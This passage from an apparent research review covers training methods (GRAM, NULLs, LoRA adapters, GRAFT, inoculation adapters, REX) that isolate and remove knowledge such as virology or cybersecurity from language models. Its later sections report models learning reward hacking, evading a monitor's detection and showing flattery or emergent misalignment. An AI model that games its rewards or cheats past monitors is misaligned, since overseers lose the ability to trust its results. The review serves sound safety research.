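| Target text | p_as | Base and matching module | Base and matching module |
| Target text | 1 − p_as | Base and matching module | Matching module only |
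| General text | p_cr | Base and one random module | Base and that module |
| General text | 1 − p_cr | Base only | Base only |

If p_as were 0, target text would never change the base, as under strict masking in SGTM. Raising p_as improves the full model but allows leakage. p_cr is meant to make the base work equally well whether a module is on or off.

Anthropic's summary of the research describes the general-purpose weights as temporarily frozen while the network learns from target text. This simplifies the main experiments. In the largest test with several domains, p_as was 0.5, so half of the target batches updated the general-purpose weights. Roland and colleagues write in their own post that they freeze these weights only some of the time.

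### Removing topics from children's stories

The first test used Simple Stories, a set of 2 million short stories written by a language model and sorted into 48 topics. Roland and colleagues chose the first four topics in alphabetical order as targets and treated the other 44 as general data. They trained a GRAM model with 26 million parameters, setting p_as to 0.3 and p_cr to 0.5. For comparison, they trained five filtered models, one on the general stories alone and four on the general stories plus one target topic each.

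With every module off, the GRAM model closely matched the filtered model that had trained on general stories alone. These are the compute ratios that Roland and colleagues report for each removed topic:

| Removed topic | Filtered model | GRAM, all modules off |
|---|---|---|
| A deadline or time limit | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Alien encounters | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Bygone eras | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cultural traditions | 0.84 | 0.85 |

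Averaged over all five configurations, the ratio on removed topics was 0.766 for GRAM and 0.780 for filtering, a difference within the margin of error. GRAM therefore left almost no capability beyond what the filtered model had, although the filtered model still had a great deal. The base model predicted stories about bygone eras as well as the baseline had after 90% of its training, and so did a model that had never trained on such stories. Predicting them mostly requires ordinary English and the conventions of children's fiction, which a model also learns from the other 44 topics.

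The difference is easier to see in the text the models produce. One prompt describes a boy called Samuel who wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound outside his home. The baseline model continued with a spaceship landing in his backyard. With its alien module off, the GRAM model wrote about tiny robots working in the fields, and the filtered model also wrote about a robot. Both stories were coherent but lacked the expected aliens.

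Roland and colleagues also tested whether the missing topics could be easily recovered by fine-tuning each model for 75 steps on 128 passages per removed topic. GRAM's ratio rose to 0.855 and the filtered models' to 0.870. For comparison, they tested MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to assign equal probability to all possible tokens when it processes target text. Its ratio rose from 0.840 to 0.983, almost the level of a model with the full training data. Because the filtered models improved too, improvement after fine-tuning is evidence of leakage only if it exceeds theirs.

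DEMix, the method with a separate MLP for each domain, had a ratio of only 0.26 on removed topics. But it also scored 0.25 on general stories and 0.18 on the topics it was supposed to keep, so it was a poor model overall. Roland and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a shared core, which means that each MLP has to learn basic language separately, and those for the target topics have few stories to learn it from. This doesn't obviously explain the low score on general stories, since the general MLP had most of the data. The average may include configurations in which a topic's MLP had to process general stories, because DEMix cannot run two MLPs at once.

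Roland and colleagues then raised the number of target topics from 4 to 20, while keeping target stories at 20% of the training text. GRAM's ratio stayed at about 0.88 on general stories and about 0.9 on retained topics. On removed topics it ranged from 0.65 to 0.74, rising modestly with the number of topics. Roland and colleagues attribute the rise to each module having less text to learn from. But the mix of topics also changed, and how much a model can learn about a topic from other stories varies widely. Training filtered models for each number of topics would distinguish between the two explanations.

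### How much target text should update the base

GRAM's close match with filtering depends on the choice of p_as. Roland and colleagues varied it on Simple Stories while holding p_cr at 0.5:

| Compute ratio | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM, p_as = 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| GRAM, p_as = 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
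| GRAM, p_as = 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

As p_as increases, all the ratios rise, including those that should stay low. At p_as = 0, GRAM scored well below the filtered models on removed topics, but it was also worse on general stories, and a generally weaker model will also predict the removed topics less well. At p_as = 1, target text always updates the base, but deleting the module still made a difference because the module had learned part of each topic. This matches the toy model's prediction that the base and the module share the new capability without masking. After fine-tuning, however, the base was nearly back to the baseline's level.

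A developer could adjust p_as to trade safety against quality, but would need at least one filtered model to find the setting that matches filtering. Roland and colleagues recommend values between 0.3 and 0.5.

The other setting, p_cr, addresses the problem Ghosal and colleagues found with full masking, where the base adapts to the module's presence. At p_cr = 0, the base did well on general stories alone (0.98) but worse with a module on (0.87), because the modules had never run on general text during training. With p_cr between 0.4 and 0.8, both figures were about 0.93. At p_cr = 1, some module was always on during training, and the base alone fell to 0.79 because it depended on them. Its ratio on removed topics was also lowest there (0.71), probably because the base was weaker overall.

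### Four dual-use domains

The more realistic test used models with 800 million parameters. The general data were 16 billion tokens of educational web text, computer code and scientific papers. The four target domains were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a specialised or private codebase. Each domain contributed 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. The general data included ordinary papers from the same repository as many of the target papers, so that a model trained without target data would still learn the format of scientific papers. Otherwise, it might do badly on the target papers merely because their format was unfamiliar.

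Roland and colleagues averaged the results over five configurations, one with no target domain and four with one domain each. They also averaged each figure over three training runs.

| Compute ratio | General text | Retained domains | Removed domains | Removed domains after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

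Before fine-tuning, MaxEnt seemed to remove the most, with a ratio below that of filtered models, which had never trained on the data. Fine-tuning then restored nearly all of the lost capability. A score below that of the filtered models can therefore be a warning sign, because lacking the knowledge should not by itself make a model worse than one that never trained on the data.

GRAM's base model stayed close to the reference, even though half of the target batches had updated it. In the toy model, p = 0.5 leaves a third of the capability in the base if general data never act on it. GRAM's much smaller gap suggests that training on general text removed most of what leaked into the base, but the two numbers aren't strictly comparable because the compute ratio is not a linear measure of knowledge.

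Some leakage probably remained. Fine-tuning widened the gap between GRAM and filtering from 0.013 to 0.052, and the 0.052 gap is larger than the margins of error. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned on only about half a million tokens per domain, roughly 1.3% of the domain's training text, and describe this as a test against a limited attacker. After fine-tuning, GRAM is still far closer to filtering than to MaxEnt.

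GRAM did better on the retained domains than filtering did. Roland and colleagues suggest that training on all four domains helped with each one. Another likely reason is that they sampled target text at three or four times its share of the data, to make up for a weakness in how the modules learned.

The ratios behind the average for removed domains vary widely. Roland and colleagues report that with only the virology module on, GRAM's ratio was 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. A model can learn little about writing Lisp from ordinary text, but web pages, code and other computer science papers cover much of what a network security paper contains. Removing a cybersecurity module therefore takes away much less than removing one for an isolated specialty, even when both removals match filtering.

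Roland and colleagues also looked at which words became harder to predict. In a sentence about latent herpes infection, the loss rose mainly on terms such as "latency" and "viral", and hardly at all on function words and general vocabulary. They saw the same pattern for nuclear physics and cybersecurity. This is consistent with targeted removal, but the evidence is only one chosen sentence per domain. MaxEnt produced the same pattern, so the pattern isn't enough to distinguish missing knowledge from suppressed knowledge.

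### Combining modules and turning them down

Each GRAM batch trained at most one module, but a vetted customer might need several, so Roland and colleagues switched on all four at once. The ratio for virology fell only slightly, from 0.985 to 0.948, and nuclear physics and cybersecurity reached about 0.95. General text fell from 0.96 to 0.90, and Lisp reached only 0.84. LoRA adapters combined less well in the same test. Roland and colleagues cannot yet clearly explain why GRAM's modules combine as well as they do.

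If all 16 combinations of the four modules work, one GRAM run replaces 16 filtered runs, but the published comparison covers only combinations with no module, one module or all four.

A module can also be partly on. In another experiment, Roland and colleagues multiplied one module's output by a number t between 0 and 1. As t increased, the ratio on that module's domain rose steadily from its ablated level to about 1, and performance on general text did not change. A developer could use this to grant partial access, which would make predictions somewhat better across the whole domain. There is no reason to expect that a virology module at half strength would supply only the harmless parts of virology.

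### When half the labels are missing

GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering appeared when Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels in a test with 400-million-parameter models. The filter treated unlabelled text as general, so the filtered model learned from all the unlabelled target documents. GRAM trained the whole network, including every module, on unlabelled text, so the matching module had a chance to absorb the knowledge in those documents.

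With all modules off, GRAM's ratio on the target domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for the filtered model. On general text it was slightly worse, at 0.96 against 0.99. In the fully labelled scaling experiment, filtering gave a ratio of 0.50 at the same model size, although that model kept virology, unlike this one. With 0.50 as the baseline, the modules kept perhaps 70% of the extra target capability out of the base.

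Fine-tuning the models on target text shrank the advantage. Roland and colleagues report that GRAM's ratio rose to 0.76, still below the filtered model's 0.85. The filtered model's ratio didn't change, presumably because that model had already learned most of what the fine-tuning could teach. Fine-tuning therefore easily restored some of what GRAM had apparently kept out of the base.

The test also does not show which module learned from the unlabelled text. Roland and colleagues infer that unrelated modules learned far less than the relevant one, but they measured only the effect of switching off all the modules together, which shows how the knowledge was divided between the base and the modules as a group. If the cybersecurity module had learned some virology from unlabelled text, a customer with access to that module would get some virology too, and this test would not reveal it.

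Half of the labels were missing at random, and Roland and colleagues leave systematic errors to future research. To get good results, they also had to shrink each module from 10% to 1.25% of the width of an ordinary MLP. A developer might have to find the right size again for other data.

### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

To see how removal changes with scale, Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, with about 20 tokens of general text for each parameter and target text equal to 1% of that. They compared GRAM with filtered models that kept virology and removed the other three domains. Some of the ratios for the removed domains, from Roland and colleagues, were:

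| Parameters | Filtering | GRAM | Filtering after fine-tuning | GRAM after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 200 million | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 2 billion | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

GRAM followed filtering closely at every size, and the small gap between them had almost closed by 5 billion parameters. The gap should have widened if leakage grew with scale. But each method was trained only once at 2 billion parameters and once at 5 billion, so the random variation at those sizes is unknown. The ratios also fell much less between the last two sizes than between earlier sizes, and single runs can't show whether the trend is levelling off.

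The widening gap is relative, as it was with Rathi and Radford's filtered models. Roland and colleagues warn that larger models are still better at the removed capabilities in absolute terms. They suspect the gap widens because a small baseline learns mostly general language, which any filtered model also learns, while specialised knowledge makes up more of what a larger baseline learns.

The improvement after fine-tuning also has a simpler cause, which is that the attacker had about half a million tokens per domain regardless of model size. That was over a fifth of the domain's entire training text for the smallest models, and repeated training on it lifted them above the baseline, but it was only about 0.2% for the largest. An attacker with more text for larger models would probably recover more.

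One result at 5 billion parameters is a clear outlier. With its virology module on, the GRAM model had a compute ratio of 1.51 on virology, compared with 1.01 for the filtered model. Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in how they added up gradients across the smaller pieces of each large training batch. Their method for the smaller GRAM models weakened what the modules learned, so they compensated by drawing target text more often. At 5 billion parameters they used a better method but kept the extra target text, so the module learned more than they intended.

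A check at 200 million parameters supports this explanation. Switching to the better method raised GRAM's ratio on retained domains from 0.75 to 1.11 but barely changed the ratio on removed domains (0.70 and 0.69). The anomaly therefore probably doesn't affect the conclusion about removal, though this check was also a single run.

### Memorization sinks

Having a module for each domain becomes impractical when there are millions of things to remove. A publisher may want to remove one book from a model, or a person may want to remove one page about themselves. NULLs is meant for such requests and builds on the memorization sinks of Ghosal and colleagues.

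The researchers first masked gradients so that repeated stories could change only a reserved set of neurons. Even before they deleted anything, the resulting model predicted new stories considerably worse than an ordinary one, partly because most of the network could no longer learn from the repeated stories. With memorization sinks, which drop the masking, every text updates the shared neurons and also switches on its own fixed selection from a pool of sink neurons. That selection is largely protected from interference by other texts.

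In a test with 100 stories repeated 128 times each, 30% of the MLP neurons were sinks, and each story used 30% of those. An ordinary model memorised the repeated stories almost perfectly. After Ghosal and colleagues deleted the sinks, the loss on these stories rose to about two thirds that of a model that had not memorised them. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, deletion closed at least half of the gap in loss between memorised and new stories. The shared neurons therefore held a substantial part of the memories.

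The method depends on detecting repeated texts, because a copy with a different identifier activates different sinks. Isolation persisted when 10% of the repetitions had the wrong identifier but was clearly worse at 50%.

### A separate mask for each of 6 million articles

In NULLs, Ghosal and colleagues applied the idea to whole sources. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia, treating each of its roughly 6 million articles as a separate source. Every MLP layer had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks. A pseudo-random number generator, seeded with each article's title, chose that article's 100 sinks. To remove an article, the developer stops the model from using that combination of sinks. Ghosal and colleagues tested this by switching on the sinks of the most similar other article in their place.

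Each sink serves about 75,000 articles (6 million × 100 ÷ 8,000), and only the combination of 100 sinks is specific to an article. Two articles share an average of just 1.25 sinks, so training on one rarely disturbs much of what the network has stored about another. When Ghosal and colleagues increased the overlap, slightly more article-specific knowledge leaked into the shared neurons.

To test what the model knew, they turned sentences from the articles into fill-in-the-blank questions and calculated a truth ratio:

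truth ratio = P(correct answer)^(1/n) ÷ average of P(wrong answer)^(1/n)

Here P is the probability the model gives to an answer, and n is the answer's length, included so that long answers don't score badly just for being long. The wrong answers are plausible alternatives. A ratio above 1 counts as knowing the fact.

Ghosal and colleagues then compared NULLs with a model retrained without the target articles, sorting the facts into three groups. Shared facts appear in several articles. Unique and inferred facts each appear in only one, but the retrained model gets the inferred facts right and the unique facts wrong. When they switched off an article's sinks, the truth ratio for its unique facts fell sharply, to about the retrained model's level. Both models retained the shared and inferred facts. The retrained model fails on unique facts by definition, but NULLs did not have to fail on the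 same ones.

Two post-hoc methods did much worse. Both damaged knowledge in similar articles about as fast as they removed the target article.

The separation seems to reduce performance little, if at all. On four general tests, the NULLs model averaged 56.0%, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters. With the right sinks on, it also recalled facts from individual articles about as well as the ordinary transformer.

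### Relearning Harry Potter

A source can also be a group of texts. In another experiment, Ghosal and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on web text and all seven Harry Potter books. They grouped the web text into 5,000 clusters of similar documents, gave each cluster its own sinks, and treated the books as one more cluster. They used a model trained on the web text alone as the reference.

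With the books' sinks turned off, the model matched the reference model in its loss on the books and on 200 questions about them. Given the opening words of the first book, it continued with a description of a city council meeting. Ghosal and colleagues also searched for unusual prompts that would make the model reproduce passages, and had no more success than with the reference model.

They then fine-tuned the models on part of the books and measured the loss on held-out passages. NULLs relearned at about the same rate as the reference. An ordinary model treated with negative preference optimisation, a post-hoc method that trains a model to give target text a low probability, recovered within 10 steps. The NULLs result is good evidence that the removal did more than suppress the text.

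### Sources are not the same as capabilities

NULLs is designed to keep whatever several sources have in common. This suits a copyright claim, where the model should forget one newspaper's article but not the events it describes. It is a problem for hazardous knowledge because, if each virology paper were a source, a fact stated in 50 papers would tend to accumulate in the shared neurons, and switching off all 50 sets of sinks would not remove it. A developer would have to group the papers into one source before training, as Ghosal and colleagues did with the books. NULLs then depends on labels in much the same way as GRAM. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that requests that don't match a predefined source remain an open problem.

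Roland and colleagues also note that GRAM can limit how often target text updates the base, whereas NULLs relies on other text to clear the shared neurons. Limiting updates may be safer for a rare technical fact that has little in common with other text, since Eichin and colleagues' results suggest that other text may interfere little with such facts.

Permanent deletion is also harder with NULLs. Ghosal and colleagues note that a developer could set an article's sink neurons to zero, but other articles use the same neurons. Removing one article this way would delete 1.25% of the pool. Removing 100 would delete about 72% of it, including most of the sinks that each remaining article depends on. In their experiments, they only switch combinations of sinks on and off, which is enough when the developer runs the model. If the weights were public, anyone who knew an article's title and how the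 generator works could switch its sinks back on.

### What stands between these models and a product

GRAM has been evaluated only by measuring loss on text. No one has shown that a GRAM model can do a practical virology task with its virology module on, or that it fails with the module off. NULLs has passed question-answering tests, but they test facts rather than skills.

Neither team tested what happens after pretraining, when developers train a model to follow instructions and behave well. Roland and colleagues say this training could strengthen or weaken the separation. If it included answers about viruses, for example, the base would learn from them directly with the virology module off, and might learn to depend on the module with it on. Ghosal and colleagues suggest penalising changes that disturb the separation, but have not tried it.

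Some capabilities may be too entangled to separate. Roland and colleagues give biology and virology as a possible example, where removing enough to make a model safe might also remove too much useful knowledge. Filtering would have the same problem, so a module that matched filtering perfectly would not help. Such a module also would not stop a capable model from working out the missing knowledge from what it still has.

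GRAM would also complicate training, and Roland and colleagues think developers of frontier models may prefer to avoid that. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

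## What remains after an adapter is taken off

GRAM requires a developer to choose the target domains before pretraining and to route gradients throughout it. Training an adapter on a finished model is simpler. If the developer freezes the original weights W, training changes only the LoRA matrices B and A, and deleting them restores the base model bit for bit. The adapter's training data cannot have affected the base model, so any capability that remains was there before the adapter was trained.

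This guarantee depends on the base staying frozen. If the base trains along with the adapter, both learn from the same errors, and in the toy model above the base ends up with half the capability when nothing masks its updates. Developers often merge an adapter, which means adding BA to W and storing only the sum, because the model then runs as fast as it did without the adapter. Anyone who still has B and A can subtract BA and recover W, apart from small rounding errors. But if training continues after the merge, later updates may build on what the adapter added, and subtracting BA no longer restores the earlier model.

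The guarantee also doesn't help if the frozen base model was already trained on the target data. If a general-purpose model was pretrained on thousands of virology papers, deleting a virology adapter doesn't remove what the base model learned from them.

In their test with half of the labels missing, Roland and colleagues trained the base for their LoRA adapters on all the unlabelled text, including target documents, and then froze it. With the adapters off, the base's compute ratio on the target domains was 0.85, the same as the filtered model's and well above GRAM's 0.60.

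### Adapters on a filtered base

When the labels are complete, the base model for the adapters is a filtered model, because Roland and colleagues trained it on general data only. They then froze it and trained one LoRA adapter for each target domain, mixing in general text so that the adapters would not harm general performance. The adapters changed only the MLP weights and had as many parameters as GRAM's modules, which meant a rank of about 128 for the 800-million-parameter model.

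At that size, the adapters performed close to filtering on general text, retained domains and removed domains. They also stayed close to filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The result on the removed domains is expected, since the base model never saw the target data. It was less clear whether the adapters could learn the domains well enough. With its adapter on, the 800-million-parameter model reached a compute ratio of about 0.95 on virology, compared with 0.98 for GRAM.

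On the children's stories, the adapters seemed to remove more than filtering did, with a ratio of 0.69 on removed topics compared with 0.78 for filtering. But the adapter method had to fit both stages into the compute budget of one ordinary training run, so its base trained for fewer steps. If the 48 topics are about equal in size, the second stage would have taken about a quarter of that budget, because the four target topics make up 8% of the stories and the stage used two batches of general stories for each batch of target stories.

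A base that trains for less time is worse at everything, including the removed topics. Dividing each method's ratio on removed topics by its ratio on general stories roughly corrects for this:

| Method | General stories | Removed topics | Removed ÷ general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Separate fine-tuned copies | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

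The apparent advantage disappears, so it probably reflects a weaker base. Another experiment, in which Roland and colleagues changed how much of the budget went to the base, is less clear. The base's ratio on general stories rose from 0.82 to 0.90, but they describe its ratio on removed topics as roughly flat, at 0.69 to 0.74. A proportional rise on removed topics would have been only about 0.07, which is hard to distinguish from the variation they saw.

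A frozen base can still have an advantage over GRAM. In a side experiment with 200 million parameters, the ratio on removed domains was 0.61 for the adapters and 0.70 for GRAM, although the two methods were almost equal on general text (0.95 and 0.94). Leakage may explain the gap, since half of GRAM's target batches updated its base. However, each result comes from a single run, and GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size in the main scaling experiment.

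When Roland and colleagues switched on all four adapters at once, performance fell in every category they compared, including virology, whereas GRAM kept most of its performance on virology. Each adapter had trained alone with the base, so it was never adjusted to work with the others. This can't fully explain the drop, because GRAM's modules never trained all together either. But GRAM's base sometimes trained on general text with a random module running, which may have made it less sensitive to active modules. The adapters' base was frozen, so it could not adjust in this way.

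GRAM and the adapter method differ in their type of module and their training procedure. To separate the effects of these two differences, Roland and colleagues trained small MLPs and LoRA adapters in models with 100 million parameters, each both with GRAM's procedure and on a frozen, filtered base. The training procedure affected the results, but the type of module made little difference. An adapter trained with GRAM's procedure therefore lacks the guarantee that a frozen base provides, even though a developer can detach it just as easily.

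Roland and colleagues caution that their experiments favoured LoRA, because each domain had little text and the adapters were trained on it for only one pass. An adapter may be too small to hold what a model would learn from much more target data.

Developers can also train larger parts separately. *FlexOlmo* (Shi et al., 2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model in which each data owner trains an expert on private data, alongside a frozen model trained on public data. Developers then combine the experts without training them together, and an owner can later withdraw an expert without retraining the rest. Since no other part of the model learned from that owner's data, withdrawing the expert removes all of the data's influence. But another owner's expert may have learned the same facts from similar documents, so this method is better suited to withdrawing a dataset than to removing a capability.

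### Whether an adapter adds a capability or brings one out

An adapter that improves a model's score may have added a capability, or it may have brought out one that the base model already had but did not show. In the second case, deleting the adapter leaves the capability in the base model, and another small adapter could bring it out again.

The number of parameters that training needs to change gives some indication of how much of a skill was already in the model. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned only small, randomly chosen sets of parameters. Training as few as 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. A hundred 16-bit numbers hold 200 bytes, about as much as two sentences of text, so they can hardly contain the skill itself, and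 most of it must have come from the pretrained model.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, looked at what an adapter does to the model's internal states. If z is the input to a layer and μ is the average input, the adapter's contribution is

BAz = BAμ + BA(z − μ)

Only the second term depends on the input. Gröger and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for 18 language models on 17 tasks, mostly question answering and text classification. Keeping only the constant first term preserved an average of 85% of the adapters' improvement.

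Gröger and colleagues then trained a much simpler adapter, which adds a fixed vector to the internal state after each layer. Models with this adapter had an average accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 74.5% with LoRA and 62.0% without an adapter. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the fixed vectors contained about 40,000 numbers and the LoRA adapter 9.2 million. A fixed vector cannot compute the answer to a question, because it is the same for every question. They conclude that the base models already had the expertise and only needed to be steered toward using it.

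The constant term alone can produce most of the improvement, but it is not necessary for doing so. When Gröger and colleagues removed it and kept the part that varies, 61% of the improvement remained. Two other ways of removing it left 84% and 75%.

Fixed vectors can also add some information. In two further tests, the models had to follow an arbitrary rule, such as a lookup table of words, which they could not have learned in pretraining. The constant term of a LoRA adapter preserved less of the improvement here (74%), but fixed vectors trained directly on these rules did as well as LoRA. The vectors must have stored the rules, while the base model supplied the ability to apply such rules. Success with a fixed vector is therefore good evidence that the base model has a general skill, but not that it has every fact it needs, so Gröger and colleagues count a capability as already present only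 if the fixed vector works on inputs outside its training data.

Whether an adapter adds something can also depend on how far pretraining has gone. Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiments on saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, an open model, from different points in its training. After 9 billion tokens, LoRA could teach the model to answer in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, but fixed vectors managed only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the vectors managed 38 to 41. The adapter seems to have given the early model something that the later one had already learned in pretraining.

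For other subjects, neither type of adapter could make up for missing pretraining. On science and expert questions, the adapted models did no better than always giving the most common answer until pretraining had reached 105 billion tokens. Training on a modest set of questions could only bring out knowledge the model already had.

None of these experiments taught a model a large body of new facts. Roland and colleagues' adapters had to learn such a body of facts from 40 million tokens per domain, and the results suggest that the adapters did add knowledge. After fine-tuning on removed story topics, the ablated model's ratio rose by 0.08, about as much as the filtered models' (0.09), so there was no sign of extra hidden knowledge in the base. An adapter on a general-purpose model is much more likely to bring out knowledge from pretraining, and removing the adapter then takes away little more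 than easy access to that knowledge.

### Removing an adapter that has learned to cheat

A developer often wants to remove an unwanted behaviour that a model learned in training but keep the rest of what it learned. Such behaviours can arise in reinforcement learning, where a program scores the model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the scoring is flawed, the model may learn *reward hacking*, or getting a high score without doing the task as intended. A monitor can flag some of these attempts, but penalising them may teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

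*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) introduces GRAFT, which uses the monitor to decide which parts of the model learn from each attempt and leaves the score unchanged. The researchers attach two adapters of equal size to a frozen model: a *retain adapter*, which they will keep, and a *forget adapter*, which they will remove. When the monitor flags an attempt, only the forget adapter learns from it, and they double its update to make up for the one the retain adapter misses. Both adapters learn from all other attempts, including any cheating that the monitor missed.

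In these steps, the retain adapter always runs with the forget adapter, so it might work badly alone. GRAFT therefore includes *anchor training*, which turns the forget adapter off and trains the retain adapter on similar tasks that offer no opportunity to cheat. GRAM and SGTM train on general text with the modules off for the same reason.

The main test used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and arithmetic puzzles that it could solve honestly or get around in several ways. The monitor caught every instance of one kind of cheating and none of the others. Without any safeguard, the model learned to cheat in most of its attempts. These are the rates for the other versions:

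| Version of the model | Attempts with cheating |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Penalty for flagged attempts | about 26% |
| Two adapters without routing, one removed | about 22% |
| GRAFT with both adapters on | up to 38% |
| GRAFT with the forget adapter removed | 1.6% |

The penalty eliminated the kind of cheating the monitor could detect, so a developer who relied on the monitor would have thought the model was honest. Without routing, both adapters learned from every attempt, and removing one left part of the tendency to cheat in the other, much as in the unmasked case of the toy model. GRAFT's final version rarely cheated and still solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the model had before reinforcement learning.

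Freezing the base does not guarantee this result, because the final model also includes the retain adapter, which could have learned any cheating the monitor missed. In the puzzle test, the other kinds of cheating never became common, probably because the detectable kind already earned the full reward, leaving little to gain from exploring others. The researchers also suggest that the forget adapter may absorb some of the undetected cheating, but they call their evidence for this weak. In exploratory experiments, the sizes of the two adapters' updates differed less clearly than Shilov and colleagues had found.

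The base model also cheated, at an initial rate of 4.7%, because the researchers had fine-tuned it on examples that included cheating to make the behavior more likely to emerge during reinforcement learning. The base weights did not change after that, so the retain adapter must have reduced the rate to 1.6%. Removing the retain adapter as well would bring back the tendency to cheat that it suppresses.

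In another test, the researchers gave the trained model programming problems that also allowed cheating. It cheated in 40% of attempts with both adapters on. Removing the forget adapter lowered the rate to 10%, close to the base model's 11.5%.

The forget adapter also trains on honest attempts, so it can learn useful things. In four of five variants of these programming tests, the adapter barely increased cheating, but removing it reduced task performance by 3 to 7 percentage points.

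Anchor training made no significant difference in the puzzle test. It mattered more in six artificial environments with a model of 135 million parameters. Without it, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two environments and below that of the untrained model in a third. The researchers suspect that it would also become critical in the puzzle test with longer training.

GRAFT was also tested in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from fixed examples. Qwen3-32B was trained on records of programming work, half of which involved cheating. Only a fifth of the cheating examples were labelled. When a prompt told the trained model to cheat, it did so on none of 99 test tasks. The model before this training and a model trained only on honest examples both cheated on about 30%, and a GRAFT model without routing cheated on about 80%.

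A rate below the filtered model's suggests suppression, as it did with MaxEnt. The frozen base could still cheat, so the retain adapter must have made the combined model ignore the instruction. The researchers note that this may be undesirable, since the model was not doing what the user asked. The comparison also used one training run per method, and most methods had low cheating rates without the prompt.

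### Adapters that carry the unwanted trait from the start

GRAFT's forget adapter learns the unwanted behaviour during the main training. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) instead train an adapter on the unwanted trait beforehand, using separate data. They freeze this adapter and attach it while a second adapter learns from data that show both a wanted and an unwanted trait, then discard the first and keep the second. Because the model already shows the unwanted trait during the main training, there is less error from which the second adapter could learn it. In the toy model's terms, the module starts close to 1, so the part that remains has little to learn.

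In one of nine tests, a model was trained on French answers that recommended dangerous extreme sports. The goal was for it to learn to answer in French without developing *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of harmful answer makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Removing the frozen adapter left a model that answered in French and was less misaligned than one trained without the adapter.

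In another test, Riché and colleagues trained a model with 70 billion parameters on French answers encoded with a cipher that the model could not use beforehand. They trained a second adapter while the frozen inoculation adapter was attached. The model learned to answer in French but did not reliably learn the cipher, although the training data contained no unencoded French. It presumably knew French already, so the second adapter only had to bring that out, while the frozen adapter already supplied the cipher.

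More of the unwanted trait remained in some tests than in others. In one test, on a model that had not been trained to follow instructions, the method only partly suppressed flattery. The wanted trait also weakened, and on average the models retained less of it than with two simpler methods. Riché and colleagues tried two variants that learn when to turn the frozen adapter down. These retained more of the wanted trait but also more of the unwanted one. The method did better on average than the alternatives, but the confidence intervals are too wide to tell by how much.

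Riché and colleagues also checked whether the unwanted trait remained but appeared only in response to certain prompts. This often happens with *inoculation prompting*, where developers use an instruction instead of an adapter to bring out the trait during training, then leave the instruction out. Prompts that merely resemble the instruction, or even say the opposite, can bring the trait back. In three tests, the researchers found no such triggers after removing the basic adapter, but they found several for the variant that retained the most of the wanted trait.

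An automated search for other triggers also found none beyond those the original model already had, although it covered only two of the tests and did not include that variant. Riché and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that the triggers are absent or much rarer. They argue that the trait should be harder to bring back because the adapter it depended on is gone. In a control experiment, a frozen adapter for an unrelated trait also somewhat reduced both the wanted and the unwanted trait. This may mean that the second adapter had learned both traits in a form that works only when the frozen one is present. If so, some of the apparent removal could be due to a trait that remains in the second adapter but has no effect without the first.

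## Moving knowledge out of a model that already has it

SGTM and GRAM control where a network stores target knowledge while the network is first learning it. A developer with a finished model has a harder problem, because the knowledge is already spread through the weights. In the toy model above, masking gradients could not move knowledge that the base already had. *Relocation*, which means moving existing knowledge into a removable part, therefore also requires weakening the base's copy.

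In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose REX (relocating into removable experts), which adds new experts to a finished mixture-of-experts model, trains the router to send target text to them, and deletes those experts before release. REX takes far less training than a new pretraining run, with at most about 270 million tokens used in the relocation stage.

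The main example below is Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. According to its developer, Qwen, the model has 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active for each token. Each of its 40 layers has a shared expert that always runs and 256 others, from which the router picks eight per token. Jin and colleagues also tested Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Intern-S2. According to InternLM's model card, *Intern-S2-Preview*, the 35-billion-parameter Intern-S2 was made by continuing Qwen3.5's pretraining. The version Jin and colleagues tested has the same number of layers and experts as Qwen3.5, so the three models probably represent only two independent families.

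Jin and colleagues ran REX on each model once for biology and once for cybersecurity, using the target texts released with the WMDP test. The biology texts are the papers that Li and colleagues used to write the test's questions. A developer trying to remove a capability in practice is unlikely to have target text that matches the danger so closely.

### Copying experts and weakening the originals

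REX starts by looking for experts that target text uses more than general text does. For each expert i, it computes

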